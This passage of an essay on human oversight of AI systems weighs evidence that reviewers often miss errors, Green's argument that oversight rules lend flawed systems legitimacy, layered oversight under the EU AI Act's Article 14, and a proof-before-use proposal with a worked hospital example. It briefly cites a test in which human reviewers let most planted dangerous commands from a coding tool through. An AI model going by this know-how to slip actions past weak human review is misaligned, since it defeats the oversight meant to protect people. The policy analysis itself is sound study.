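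The claim about people's abilities is too strong as a general rule. Testers of a coding tool let most planted dangerous commands through, but exam proctors rejected many more false alerts after their instructions changed. How well people catch errors seems to depend heavily on the task and the design. They may also get worse at it as AI improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* cites research suggesting that people trust accurate systems more, and that people who trust a system more are less likely to notice when it fails.

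Whether oversight rules give flawed systems legitimacy depends on what governments would do without the rules. A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision fits Green's view that they do. The court allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. If they had not been, the court might have excluded the score. But a government that gives up on human oversight may automate more. The UK's 2025 reform made fully automated decisions easier, and Parliament did not require proof that the algorithms were sound.

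#### Oversight as one safeguard among several

One reply is that nobody should expect a reviewer to make a bad system safe. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one layer of a wider system of risk management. They also divide oversight into layers, in which one person corrects individual outputs, developers look for patterns over weeks and retrain the AI, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. Article 14 fits this view because it gives oversight a particular role where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements.

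This answers Green only if the other layers work and reviewers catch some of what those layers miss. In the coding-tool test, people stopped very few of the commands that the automated check missed, so an agency that counted human review as a full second safeguard would have overestimated its protection.

#### Proof before use

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a reviewer's presence counts as a safeguard until something goes wrong.

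The invented hospital could set a pass mark before it let any plan take effect automatically. Suppose it will accept wrong plans for at most 5 per cent of patients, and the AI is wrong for 8 per cent. Nurses correct five in six of the errors they catch, so the required catch rate *c* follows from

0.08 × (1 − *c* × 5/6) = 0.05

which gives 45 per cent, even if the nurses never spoil a good plan. Team A, with its catch rate of 30 per cent, would fail. The hospital would then have to improve the AI, give the nurses more time or go without the default.

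Such a requirement has drawbacks. A small clinic may not have enough cases for a precise test, and delay is harmful if the existing process is worse than the AI. Nurses may also perform better in a trial than in their third year of accepting preselected plans, so the hospital would have to repeat the test after the default took effect.
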